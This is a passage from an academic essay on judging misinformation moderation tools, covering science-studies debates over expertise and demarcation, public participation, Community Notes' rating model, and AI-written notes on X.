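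Critics of moderation tools can call a label wrong only if some judgements are better supported than others. For example, the finding that software wrongly labels tweets in African American English as toxic depends on a better-supported judgement that the tweets aren't toxic.

A determined relativist can answer that the trial is "better" only by the standards of people who trust trials. Even if that is right, it makes little difference to the usual moderation dispute, in which both sides share most of their standards. The person who wrote the flu post cites a study, so he already accepts studies as evidence, and a critic can show by that standard that he has misread this one. The critic could not argue this way if the two did not share a standard, for example if the post had cited a dream as evidence.

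### Marres against demarcation

Marres (2018), in *Why We Can't Have Our Facts Back*, doesn't draw the sceptical conclusion. She thinks public indifference to facts is a real threat, and she still distinguishes more valid contributions to public knowledge from less valid ones. She objects to demarcation, which means drawing a line between legitimate knowledge and what doesn't count as knowledge. Her main example is Factmata, a London start-up that planned to compare online claims with a database of verified statements. She traces the idea to philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to break statements down into simple observations and check those. In her view, this seemingly technical procedure also ends up sorting people into those who can tell knowledge from nonsense and those who can't.

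Marres is most persuasive about who is to blame for misinformation. Like the Bristol group, she thinks that a tool for spotting bad posts can distract from the platform's own part in spreading them. Such a tool leaves the ranking system unchanged and makes misinformation look like the fault of bad sources and careless readers. She cites a Guardian report that traced a false story about the politician Jeremy Corbyn to a 19-year-old student in Southend, and doubts that people like him are responsible for fake news.

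This criticism fits warning labels better than demotion, because demotion does change what the ranking system shows, though only for flagged posts. Her evidence also relies on the practice she criticises. She cites a study in which the truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people on Twitter, and the researchers used fact-checkers' verdicts to decide which stories were true.

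Marres also warns that fact-checking may harden the division between "evidence-loving progressives and lie-condoning conservatives". She points to an analysis of Facebook in which the communities that shared certain fake stories barely overlapped with those that shared the debunkings. This shows that corrections failed to reach the communities sharing the fake stories, but not that corrections drove people apart. When He and colleagues had people use a fact-checking chatbot, most followed its verdicts whatever its political slant. However, their experiments didn't measure how people feel when a platform labels their own posts, which is more likely to cause resentment.

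Her remaining criticisms concern digital technology in general. Volkswagen's software recognised when a car was being tested for emissions and kept the exhaust clean until the test was over. Marres infers from this that computers are undermining the evidence that public accountability depends on, and that checking statements against a fixed record can't repair the damage. The comparison suits classifiers, since they too can pass a test by exploiting features of the test. But engineers exposed Volkswagen by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, which is a clear case of checking a claim against the world.

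She also argues that platforms already embody demarcation. Data analysts privately learn a great deal about users, while the platforms are designed to treat those users as people with tastes and opinions to influence. This arrangement produces plenty of facts, but the public doesn't see them. That is a good reason for a platform to publish the evidence behind a label and the data on how a post spread, but a weaker reason to give up labels.

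### What would Marres's tool do with a false cure?

Marres wants more attention to "experimental facts" instead of demarcation. These are statements whose truth is still unstable and which people test and reformulate in public. Her example is the 2016 campaign bus claim that leaving the European Union would free £350 million a week for the National Health Service. Britain's statistics watchdog called it a clear misuse of statistics. Marres argues that the claim later became "less un-true", because its popularity became evidence of wide public concern about the state of the health service.

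She conflates two claims. The slogan's popularity is evidence that voters cared about hospitals, but not of how much money Brexit would release. The idea of unstable truth does have some merit, though. A government can make a spending promise come true, and scientists may not yet know the answer to a question, such as whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. In such cases, an account that shows its date and that people can revise serves readers better than a permanent label.

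No speech or new alliance of campaigners, however, could make "Drinking bleach cures Covid" less untrue, and a public test would poison people. Marres needn't wait for such a test, because she accepts that stable facts have their place in public debate. So a tool built on her view could call the claim false straight away. It might then add what fact-checking tools usually leave out, such as how the ranking system spread the post and what worry made people receptive to it. For the flu post, it might also invite nurses and parents to add what they had seen.

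But somebody has to decide which of these treatments a claim receives, and Marres gives no rule for it. The man selling the bleach will insist that his cure is still under debate. To reject that argument, the tool's designers have to separate settled questions from open ones, which is a form of demarcation, even if it sorts questions and not people. *The Responsibilities and Obligations of STS in a Moment of Post-Truth Demagoguery* (Hoffman, 2018) describes the awkward position of scholars who defend science while staying agnostic about "the facts". In her reply, Marres recalled that she had argued for re-evaluating the thesis that demarcation is over, given the return of problems such as bias and deception, which comes close to conceding that designers need such a line.

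Marres also believes that the statements everyone can agree on tend to lie at the margins of debate. But for someone about to drink bleach, the settled fact is what matters. On vaccines, though, she has some support from the Facebook study by Allen and colleagues, who attributed most of the harm to stories that fact-checkers hadn't flagged.

### Did critics of science help its deniers?

*Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour, 2004) quotes the Republican strategist Frank Luntz, who advised his party to keep the lack of scientific certainty about global warming "a primary issue". Latour had spent years showing the public how uncertain facts are while scientists are making them, and he now asked whether he had been wrong. He saw an uncomfortable likeness between conspiracy theorists and hasty readers of social theory. Both start by disbelieving the official account and then attribute everything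 to powerful, hidden agents.

He didn't renounce constructivism. He wrote that the aim had always been to get closer to facts, and that anything people have constructed is fragile and needs care. He also denied that his field had ever explained scientific facts in social terms. Sociologists had tried, he said, but their methods had failed on any solid fact.

Latour also accused critics of a double standard. They treat what they disbelieve as a mere projection of power and the causes they believe in as hard facts, he argued, and never compare the two. Someone who dismisses every misinformation label as an exercise of power, but cites a tool's measured error rate as a plain fact, applies this double standard. Latour's alternative is more an attitude than a test, because he wants facts that people have assembled "according to due process" but doesn't specify the process.

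The argument resumed after Oxford Dictionaries made "post-truth" its word of the year for 2016. Sergio Sismondo, then editor of the journal *Social Studies of Science*, wrote that STS was not responsible for post-truth politics. Collins, Evans and Martin Weinel answered in *STS as science or politics?* (2017) that the logic of symmetry invites exactly the scepticism about experts that had come to dominate politics. They saw a "clear resonance" between the two positions but left open whether STS had any causal influence. Lynch (2017), in *STS, symmetry and post-truth*, thought it "the height of hubris" to suggest that such a small field had given rise to manufactured controversies, and he defended the field again in *We Have Never Been Anti-Science* (2020).

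The historical record supports Sismondo and Lynch on the question of influence. A tobacco company's memo contained the phrase "Doubt is our product" in 1969, seven years before Bloor published the symmetry rule. Luntz's tactic doesn't need constructivism either, because it demands more certainty than any science can provide. Collins gives a similar case in an essay that the campaign site AIDSTruth reposted. Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa denied antiretroviral drugs to pregnant women with HIV, and some people defended this by saying that nobody could prove the drugs safe and effective beyond doubt.

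Collins and his colleagues overstate a real problem with the logic of symmetry. A sociologist who applies symmetry takes no view on who is right, which neither invites scepticism nor rules it out. But an evaluator has to judge who is right. Holman (2020), in *STS, Post-truth, and the Rediscovery of Bullshit*, considers it a central drawback of STS that it offers no epistemic grounds for identifying people who are plainly bullshitting. Those grounds have to come from elsewhere, such as toxicology in the case of the bleach.

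### Whose judgement counts?

Collins and Evans tried to supply some grounds in 2002. In their account, STS had dealt with the Problem of Legitimacy by showing that decisions about technology should draw on more people than certified experts, but it had not settled how many more, which they called the Problem of Extension. The question is urgent because political decisions are needed sooner than scientists can reach consensus, so someone has to choose which experts to rely on while the dispute continues. A platform has to make the same choice on the first day of a rumour.

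Collins and Evans responded by treating expertise as something real that people acquire through experience, with or without a certificate. People with contributory expertise know enough to advance a field. Those with interactional expertise can discuss it intelligently with the contributors, as a good health reporter can with immunologists. Referred expertise is experience of one field that helps a person manage work in a related one. Most readers have none of these and rely on discrimination, which is judging a claim by signs such as whether it is consistent or suspiciously self-serving. A physicist has no special standing outside his specialism, so a Nobel Prize in physics doesn't make his post about vaccines more credible.

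The standard case is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated their hills. The farmers knew a lot about how sheep and rainwater behave there, but government scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans count the farmers simply as experts, and dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that anybody might have some. Other citizens keep their political right to a say, but that right doesn't improve their technical judgement.

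Collins and Evans also separate what influences a belief from what ought to influence it. The historian Steven Shapin had shown that local politics affected what anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh concluded about the brain, but it doesn't follow that they should have consulted the politicians.

Collins and Evans' scheme is more developed than their justification for it. They say that they prefer a society in which specialists settle specialist questions, and admit that they have "almost nothing to say" about why astronomy qualifies and astrology doesn't. A later paper on Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* page presented the old criteria of good science as aspirations that could help to form a good society. This is candid, but it won't persuade anyone with other aspirations. A better reason to trust a vaccine trial is that its result depends on what the vaccine does.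 A reviewer in *American Scientist* objected that, in practice, the scheme works when one specialty is clearly relevant but much less well when several compete. In a lawsuit against the drug company Merrell Dow, for example, judges had to choose among epidemiology, animal experiments and structural chemistry.

In *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) and again in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), Wynne objected to how Collins and Evans had used his work. He grants that scientists know more about technical questions in their own fields, but argues that people often disagree with experts about which question matters, and that the extent of lay expertise was never the issue. When officials call something a "risk issue", they assume that the public cares only about risk, which leaves ignorance as the only explanation for dissent. The flu post ends with the question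 of why nobody is talking about this, which may be a complaint that the health service isn't frank about side effects. A "false" label would be correct about the flu but wouldn't address that complaint.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, also replied, in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). She argued that institutions such as courts help determine what counts as relevant expertise, and that citizens need a part in decisions so that they can challenge how experts have framed a problem. *No Funeral Bells* (2017), which she wrote with Hilton Simmet, applies this argument to post-truth politics. Jasanoff and Simmet want governments to explain who generated public facts, in response to which concerns, and with what opportunities for deliberation. A platform could attach the same information to a label.

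### Two reports after a vaccination

The hardest case in this continuing quarrel is the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025), in *Virtual diversity revisited*, complain that colleagues led by Jasanoff and Wynne supported parents who believed that MMR had caused their children's autism. Epidemiologists had found no detectable rise in autism in countries that adopted the vaccine. As evidence about Wynne, the paper cites Evans's notes from a 2008 workshop, in which Wynne describes the parents as asking "relevant questions" that others had unreasonably dismissed. Someone can believe that and still accept that the vaccine doesn't cause autism, so the notes don't show that Wynne endorsed the false claim.

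A parent who saw signs of autism soon after an MMR jab and a woman whose period came late after a Covid jab started with the same kind of evidence, since each had noticed one thing follow another. In spring 2021, a tool might have matched the woman's post to a fact-check of the rumour that Covid vaccines cause infertility, and demoted her post.

| Position | What an evaluator could say about the label | What the evaluator would still need |
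|---|---|---|
| Bloor's symmetry | The same matching rule and the same trust in fact-checkers produced this label and the correct ones | Grounds for calling this one wrong |
| Haraway and Harding | The trials hadn't asked about periods, so researchers should start from what women had noticed | Measurements to test what they noticed |
| Marres | The tool treated an open question as settled and put the blame on the person who raised it | A rule for telling open questions from settled ones |
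| Latour | The verdict was fragile, and its makers should have gathered more evidence before relying on it | An idea of how much is enough |
| Collins and Evans | The question belonged to specialists in reproductive health, and nobody consulted them | A way to choose when specialists disagree |
| Wynne | The fact-check on infertility dealt with a question that the woman hadn't asked | Evidence on the question she did ask |
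| Jasanoff | The platform owes her an account of who made the label and how she can contest it | A judgement on whether the label is correct |

An evaluator who wants to remove this label but keep the one on the MMR claim has to rely on what researchers found, not on where either label came from or how many people felt dismissed. By spring 2021 researchers had studied MMR and autism for two decades without finding a link. They hadn't yet investigated the woman's claim about periods, so the strongest label a tool could have justified for her post was "unproven".

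## Does public participation make a moderation tool legitimate?

Researchers could show that a platform was wrong to demote the woman's post about her late period, but they couldn't give her a say in how the tool worked. Many proponents of RRI think people like her should have a say, and that this makes a tool more legitimate. "More legitimate" could mean that the platform gains a better right to act, or only that more people accept what it does, and the evidence for each is different.

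### The case for participation, and a missing mandate

The simplest reason to consult the public about a moderation tool is that it governs people who never agreed to it. Owen and colleagues also expected participation to improve decisions. A nurse on a citizens' panel might notice that the matching tool would bury her correction of the flu rumour, and the engineers could fix that before launch.

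In an early critique, *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?*, van Oudheusden (2014) shares RRI's aims but objects that its proponents treat discussion as neutral and say little about power. Participants argue strategically, and some have more influence than others. The choice of method also favours some of them before anyone speaks. Somebody who thinks elected politicians should settle the matter has to argue for this in a forum built on a different idea of democracy. The participants, unlike a parliament, have no mandate, so nobody has to follow their recommendations.

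Van Oudheusden's example is NanoSoc, a Flemish project that began in 2006. Social scientists brought nanotechnology researchers from two institutes together with citizens and other interested parties to discuss which developments were likely and which were desirable. They assumed that more viewpoints would lead to better decisions. The participants had different aims, however. Some thought the public mainly needed teaching, and many scientists and industry representatives saw the project as a way to influence policy, while the organisers cared more about mutual learning. When these aims clashed, the organisers appealed for cooperation, with little success. Van Oudheusden concludes that NanoSoc had no tangible effect on research strategy at either institute, although nobody did a formal follow-up study.

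One project can't show that participation generally fails. NanoSoc also had no mandate, which explains its lack of effect at least as well as the neglect of power does. The SPICE review, by contrast, was backed by EPSRC funding.

Van Oudheusden suggests that participants first negotiate the rules of discussion, that organisers record sessions and show people how they treat one another, and that the exercise feed into representative politics. Recordings might show that a platform's product manager does half the talking, but she could still overrule the panel afterwards.

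Penttilä (2024), in *On with critique!*, develops the objection through immanent critique, which means judging a framework by its own standards. RRI is meant to be inclusive, so a critic should check who is included. Penttilä cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report on military AI that recommended RRI as an inclusive approach. The report's list of participants covered research, academia, the private sector and government, but not the public.

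Penttilä also borrows the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's distinction between substantive and formal bias. Substantive bias is prejudice, as when a moderator removes posts because she dislikes the posters' religion. Formal bias is harder to see because it lies in a system's design. The system may work efficiently and apply the same rule to everyone, but somebody chose that rule over other workable ones, and the choice can favour some interests. For example, Snopes checks what most readers ask about, which disadvantages small communities.

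Penttilä proposes letting the public help design the framework for participation, and taking activism seriously as a form of participation. Feenberg counts any public activity as democratic if it respects other people's rights. But anti-vaccine campaigners are activists too, and supporters and opponents of a campaign against labelling false cancer cures would disagree about whether it respects patients' rights. Penttilä gives good reasons to listen to people outside the official forum, but no way to decide between them when they want opposite things.

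### Who takes part, and what if they reject moderation?

The people Neumann and colleagues list as affected, from those who post a claim to those it describes, are already too many to meet in one room. The list also leaves out people who don't use the platform. A baby too young for a measles vaccine, for example, is affected by what other parents read, and somebody would have to speak for her. Whoever picks the participants therefore has a good deal of power over the result.

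Suppose a platform invites 24 randomly chosen users to advise on the matching tool, and five of them believe no platform should reduce the reach of a lawful post. If the chair asks only which posts to demote, those five can either stay silent or help design something they oppose. This is van Oudheusden's point about the choice of method. A fairer panel would start by asking whether to demote posts at all, keep "do nothing" and "show the fact-check beside the post" among the options, and publish the minority's reasons.

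The five may still lose, and the tool will then apply to their posts without their consent. At best, like the losers of a fair election, they get a chance to persuade people and another chance later. The panel has a weaker claim to legitimacy than an election, though, because millions of other users did not choose its members and cannot vote them out. A small panel is therefore better at finding objections than at authorising a platform to override them.

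### Do people trust a jury of users?

A panel might still make decisions more acceptable to everyone else. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) expected juries of users to seem more legitimate than experts because juries are democratic and independent of the platform.

The researchers recruited American Facebook users through Mechanical Turk and kept 93 after attention checks. Each participant saw four real Facebook posts, each with an invented decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers attributed one decision to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to an expert panel and one to a "digital jury" of users, and chose the outcomes at random. The posts came from a pool of nine, three of them about misinformation. The researchers picked the nine mostly because people in an earlier survey disagreed about them.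 Participants then answered five questions, such as whether the decision-maker could be trusted and whether Facebook should keep using it. The answers added up to a score between 5 and 25.

Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. The one-point difference between experts and contractors could have been due to chance. Participants also compared all four directly at the end.

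| Decision-maker | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Digital jury | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half of the participants considered the algorithm the most impartial, yet it was also among the least trusted, often because people thought it couldn't understand context. About 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views. Experts did well even though the descriptions gave little information about them. (One participant did ask, "what are the experts experts in?")

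Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered much more than who made it. Moving from strong disagreement to strong agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the gap between experts and algorithms. Pan and colleagues found no sign that any of the four decision-makers made an unwelcome decision easier to accept, though with 93 participants they could have missed a modest effect.

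*Journalistic interventions matter*, published in the HKS Misinformation Review in 2024, reports a larger survey whose results also favour professionals. The 1,003 American adults surveyed rated labels from professional fact-checkers as more effective than labels from algorithms or other users. Effectiveness isn't quite the same as legitimacy, since someone can think a label works and still deny the platform's right to apply it.

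Neither result shows that participation is pointless. Pan's participants judged juries from a short description, and none of them had served on one. People who take part in a decision may feel differently about it, but on a large platform almost no one will serve on any particular jury. A majority's preference for experts also doesn't establish that experts have the right to decide.

### How Community Notes turns votes into a decision

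Community Notes avoids the problem of a small jury by letting a very large number of volunteers take part. Contributors rate a proposed note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. It doesn't simply count the votes. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, its core is a model that tries to predict every rating from four components:

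predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean is the typical rating across the system. A rater's intercept is high if that person finds most notes helpful. The factors capture viewpoint, which the software estimates from who tends to agree with whom, without data on how anyone votes. In practice, a negative rater factor goes with left-leaning rating habits and a positive one with right-leaning habits. If a rater and a note have factors with the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a better rating. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for raters' generosity and political sympathy.

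For example, suppose 20 people rate two notes on the flu post. Fifteen have a factor of −1 and five have a factor of +1. None of them rates notes unusually generously, and the overall mean is 0.3. Note A calls the author an anti-vaccine liar. Note B explains that the study found sore arms and mild fevers, and links to the study.

| | "Helpful" votes from the 15 | "Helpful" votes from the 5 | Overall | Note factor | Note intercept |
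|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 15 | 1 | 80% | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 12 | 4 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

A simple vote would score the two notes equally. For note A, the model has to predict an average of 1 on one side and 0.2 on the other. This requires a note factor of −0.4, which adds 0.4 for the fifteen and subtracts 0.4 for the five, leaving an intercept of 0.3. For note B, both sides average 0.8, so viewpoint makes no difference and the intercept is 0.8 minus 0.3, or 0.5. In this example, the intercept depends on the midpoint between the two sides' averages, not on how many people each side has, so another hundred left-leaning raters who liked note A wouldn't raise its intercept.

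A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks. The real model also pulls intercepts towards zero when there are few ratings, so note B is less certain to pass than it looks. Laprevotte calculates that the effect is like starting every note with about nine neutral ratings. With note B's factor held at zero, its intercept would be only 0.35 after 20 ratings, and it would need 36 ratings in total, all of the same quality, to reach 0.40.

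This protects the system against flukes and small groups of friends, but it also means that a note close to the threshold can drop below it because somebody rated it helpful, if that person rates so generously that the vote carries little information. X has also added other models, including one since late 2025 that can approve notes with fewer ratings, so the formula describes only the core of the system.

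### How many notes appear, and who decides?

Laprevotte's test set contains 857,256 notes that people and AI systems wrote between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026. X showed 91,670 of them (10.7%). Laprevotte cites research that put the average delay between a post and its note at 26 hours. Laprevotte also cites a figure of 6% for the share of notes that Meta publishes on its own platforms.

Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that met the core model's other conditions but fell short of the 0.40 intercept. A third of them had good enough ratings and only needed more of the same. Of the notes in this third that were at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. Many notes therefore fail because too few people rate them, rather than because raters disagree.

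Notes work when they appear, but delays greatly reduce their effect. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached, and another in which notes roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. However, Laprevotte cites research in which notes historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If reposts follow the same pattern, a 46% drop in the last fifth prevents only about 9% of the total. That may be why researchers who studied the programme's introduction found only limited reductions in engagement with misinformation across the platform.

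X could show more notes by changing its rules. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of at least five notes that X has already shown. This would have added 35,945 notes. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate notes. Of these ratings, 85.8% were favourable for the additional notes, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X's system had approved.

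The proposal also shows how much power the rules give particular people. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under X's current system. Adding the new rule cut this to 5.6%, but let five accounts working together push a note through 17.7% of the time, up from 4.0%. Contributors vote on notes, but X sets the threshold, and so decides whether wrongly hidden notes are worse than wrongly published ones. Van Oudheusden's complaint applies here, although X publishes the algorithm and the data, so outsiders can at least measure what the rules do.

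The way the model represents disagreement is also a kind of formal bias, in Feenberg's sense. It places raters along one main line, so a religious or linguistic minority whose interests don't match either end may have little effect on which notes appear, even though the formula treats its members like everyone else.

Such problems could be worse outside the United States. The Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, concluded in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) that notes could improve debate and freedom of expression if they were fast, numerous and hard to manipulate. It also warned of risks under repressive governments, around some elections and in conflicts. The Board doubted that notes were suitable as a platform's main defence against misinformation even in the best circumstances, according to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board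 Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*.

### What changed when AI began writing notes?

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025, and a year later it was showing 86% more notes a day. An AI writer must first submit 50 test notes, and software checks that the links work and that the language isn't abusive or opinionated. After that, the number of notes it may submit each day depends on how raters judge its work. A writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. Of 65 accounts that started the test, 32 later published notes for rating.

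Miller and colleagues report that X's own writer produced 41% of proposed notes in June 2026 but used only 22% of all ratings. It saves raters' time partly by checking the ratings on its notes every minute and deleting notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. But a note deleted because the first three raters disliked it never reaches other people who might have found it useful.

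Of the posts that ended up with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written proposals and 30% had only human-written ones. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note, found it good enough and didn't write another. Some probably did, but others may never have seen the post or may have stopped writing notes. This is worth checking because human contributions fell after Grok arrived on X.

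An outside test gives a better idea of quality. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X showed only 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18.

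The claim that the AI's advantage extends across the political spectrum is generous. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. American conservatives complain most about biased moderation, so platforms especially need to gain their trust, and better-written notes may help least with that group.

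Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and more neutral language than the human notes. But when they criticised an AI note, they were more likely to call it unnecessary (37%, compared with 26% for human notes), often because it corrected a joke. Participants can easily supply the local knowledge needed to recognise such jokes.

In February 2026 X also introduced collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions published by early May. The suggestions generally improved the notes, yet only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones.

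One reason is that few people took part. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 23 for the median human note. Only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second, and each version has to collect ratings afresh. Although the invitation was open to every contributor, it attracted mainly veterans, who had cast 936 ratings on average, compared with 252 among raters of other notes. Their political leanings were also more polarised.

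De and colleagues used language models to sort the suggestions and to judge which ones the AI had adopted. The AI adopted 38% of criticisms of sources, but only 1.2% of value judgements and 4% of objections to using AI at all. It is right to ignore a value judgement such as "this politician is a disgrace", which doesn't belong in a factual note. But an objection to AI-written notes may be a reasonable view about how X should run the system. A contributor who types that objection into the suggestion box is sending it to a program that can only rewrite the note, whereas NanoSoc's organisers at least heard the people who disagreed with their method.

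### Can a vote settle a factual question?

An injected flu vaccine contains no live virus, no matter how many people vote that it causes flu. Votes can be good evidence about facts, and politically balanced crowds have nearly matched professional fact-checkers, but only if the voters know something about the subject and don't all make the same mistake. Political balance doesn't rule out shared mistakes, because raters on the left and the right can trust the same overconfident virologists.

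Raters of Community Notes vote on whether a note is helpful, not whether it is true. Still, Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about Covid vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. The absence of a note is much weaker evidence about a post's accuracy. In the worked example, if one side unanimously found a note helpful and the other unanimously didn't, its intercept would be 0.2, however strong the evidence behind it. The system would show no note on a false claim for as long as one political side refused to accept the correction.

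Community Notes mostly acts when both sides like the decision. This may help people accept the system, because Pan and colleagues found that people judge a process mainly by whether they like its decisions. But it also leaves some of the most divisive falsehoods alone. A platform can't responsibly wait for agreement on a claim that drinking bleach cures Covid, so it needs another procedure for such claims and has to defend that procedure on grounds other than agreement.

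A review of the matching tool would therefore have to send different questions to different people.

| Question | Who can help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the flu jab cause flu? | Researchers with trials and laboratory tests |
| Does this Spanish post repeat the rumour or mock it? | Several people who know the idiom |
| What happens to people whose posts the tool demotes by mistake? | Those people, along with error rates for each language |
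| How many mistaken demotions are acceptable? | A representative body, within limits that protect minorities |
| May the platform demote lawful posts at all? | Legislators and courts, and users through a process that could end in "no" |

Participation is most useful in the middle three rows. A citizens' panel that refused to launch the tool in Spanish because 12% of its matches were wrong would be judging how much harm is acceptable, which it is well placed to do. If the same panel voted that the nurse's correction had spread the rumour, it would be mistaken, and she should be able to appeal to someone who would read what she wrote.

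## Can these frameworks influence the platforms and funders that decide?

A citizens' panel can vote against launching a tool in Spanish, but the vote has no effect unless someone who controls the money or the software acts on it. EPSRC had that control over the SPICE balloon, but the sociologists in CLARITI did not have it over the classifier.

Most attempts to widen the evaluation of technology have relied on goodwill. Researchers who followed several of these attempts in laboratories, universities and companies found real but mostly small changes. Since 2025 such goodwill has been scarcer, because the American government and the largest social media company have turned against much of the work on misinformation.

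### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher developed midstream modulation during nearly three years in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. "Midstream" is the stage between deciding to fund research and deciding how to use or regulate the results. Fisher put the method's questions about a decision on one sheet of paper, which a scientist and a visiting social scientist fill in together repeatedly during the research.

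In Fisher's standard example, a doctoral researcher remarked that an experimental material was "messy". Stavrianakis writes in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* that the laboratory's director had specified that material and no other. After a few weeks of discussing alternatives, the researcher switched to one that worked better and was better for the environment. The change opened a new line of research for the whole laboratory.

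The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal funder of basic research, then paid for a larger trial. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) reports 20 studies by ten doctoral students, who each spent time in two laboratories. One scientist first described a discussion of how he disposed of nanomaterials as "a waste of time". Soon afterwards he stopped putting them in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous waste, which the group couldn't settle. Another was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. He switched from the wet cycle, where he had found nothing, to the dry cycle, where he found a good deal. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

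Schuurbiers (2011), in *What happens in the Lab*, describes two of these studies, in Delft and Arizona, more fully. He worked closely with four doctoral researchers for 12 weeks each, and interviewed four others only at the beginning and end. At a final group meeting, he pointed out that people were opening cupboards while still wearing gloves that might carry a toxic chemical. The group argued about safety rules, and within days several members started wearing lab coats, which nobody had seemed to bother with before.

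Schuurbiers calls this first-order learning, in which people get better at meeting goals and rules they already accept. In second-order learning they reconsider the goals and values themselves. One researcher, choosing between a mouse gene and a human gene, admitted having moral doubts about putting "a piece of human in a micro-organism", though he and his supervisors had discussed only the technical side of the choice. Schuurbiers values such conversations mainly for the reflection they prompt, and concedes that they didn't necessarily produce visible changes in practice. The builders of a misinformation classifier would be doing first-order learning if they noticed that every Hindi claim in the data is false, and second-order learning if they asked whether anyone should demote posts based on a classifier's output.

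The evidence is encouraging but thin. The laboratories had agreed to take part, the visitors wrote the accounts of their own effect, and Fisher and Guston were reporting to the agency that had funded them. Causes are also hard to separate. One of Schuurbiers's researchers found a calculation error while he was both explaining his work to Schuurbiers and preparing a talk for colleagues, and he credited both. A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that only some changes had lasted. He thought these were the ones that suited the student's own research aims.

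Embedded critics also depend on their hosts. Schuurbiers acknowledges that they have no authority and must stay on good terms, which becomes a problem when the two sides seriously disagree about values. Stavrianakis took part in the same programme in Basel, where a biologist asked him why some scientists had made a pig glow green, then answered that they could and it was fun. The biologist added, "I don't need any justification," and left the table. Stavrianakis thinks the method left scientists more firmly attached to their own norms, because it gave the two sides no room to define a problem together.

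Midstream modulation therefore works best on decisions that researchers can change and have little reason to defend, such as some choices about training data. It is less suited to a platform's decision to demote lawful posts, because an engineer can't change that decision alone and the company may have strong reasons to keep it.

### What universities did with responsible innovation

Funders could give such work more weight by making grants depend on it. Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2020), in *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, examined how far EPSRC had done so. They interviewed 11 of the council's staff and 13 academics, and searched calls for proposals, grant applications and reports from doctoral training centres. Two of the four researchers had helped write EPSRC's framework, so they had no obvious motive to play down its success.

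EPSRC mentioned responsible innovation in 5% of its calls in 2013 and 34% in 2016. However, 59% of the calls that mentioned it over the whole period only pointed applicants to the framework, often in a standard paragraph at the end, and just two made it part of how EPSRC would judge proposals. One member of staff explained that "it is always research quality first".

In any given year, fewer than 1.5% of applications mentioned responsible innovation. Ordinary applications, in which researchers choose their own subject, contained eight mentions between 2009 and early 2017. EPSRC funded 115 doctoral training centres after encouraging them to include responsible innovation. Of these, 91% reported some activity related to ethics, but only 3.5%, about four centres, reported training based on the framework.

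A keyword search will miss scientists who consult the public or question their own aims without using the official term, but the interviews support the same conclusion. Academics said that promotion panels and national research assessments rewarded other work, and that responsible innovation could even harm a junior researcher's career by taking time away from that work. Some universities relabelled existing activities, such as safety checks, research ethics and outreach, as responsible innovation. Owen and colleagues also describe "decoupling", in which an organisation adopts a policy on paper without changing its daily work.

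They concluded that encouragement wasn't enough, and recommended that national assessments examine whether universities practise responsible innovation and what difference it makes. EPSRC had already become firmer in 2018, when it required the next round of training centres to teach the framework to every doctoral student and show that they had set aside resources for it. That is a much stronger incentive than a paragraph at the end of a call, although a compulsory course can also become a formality.

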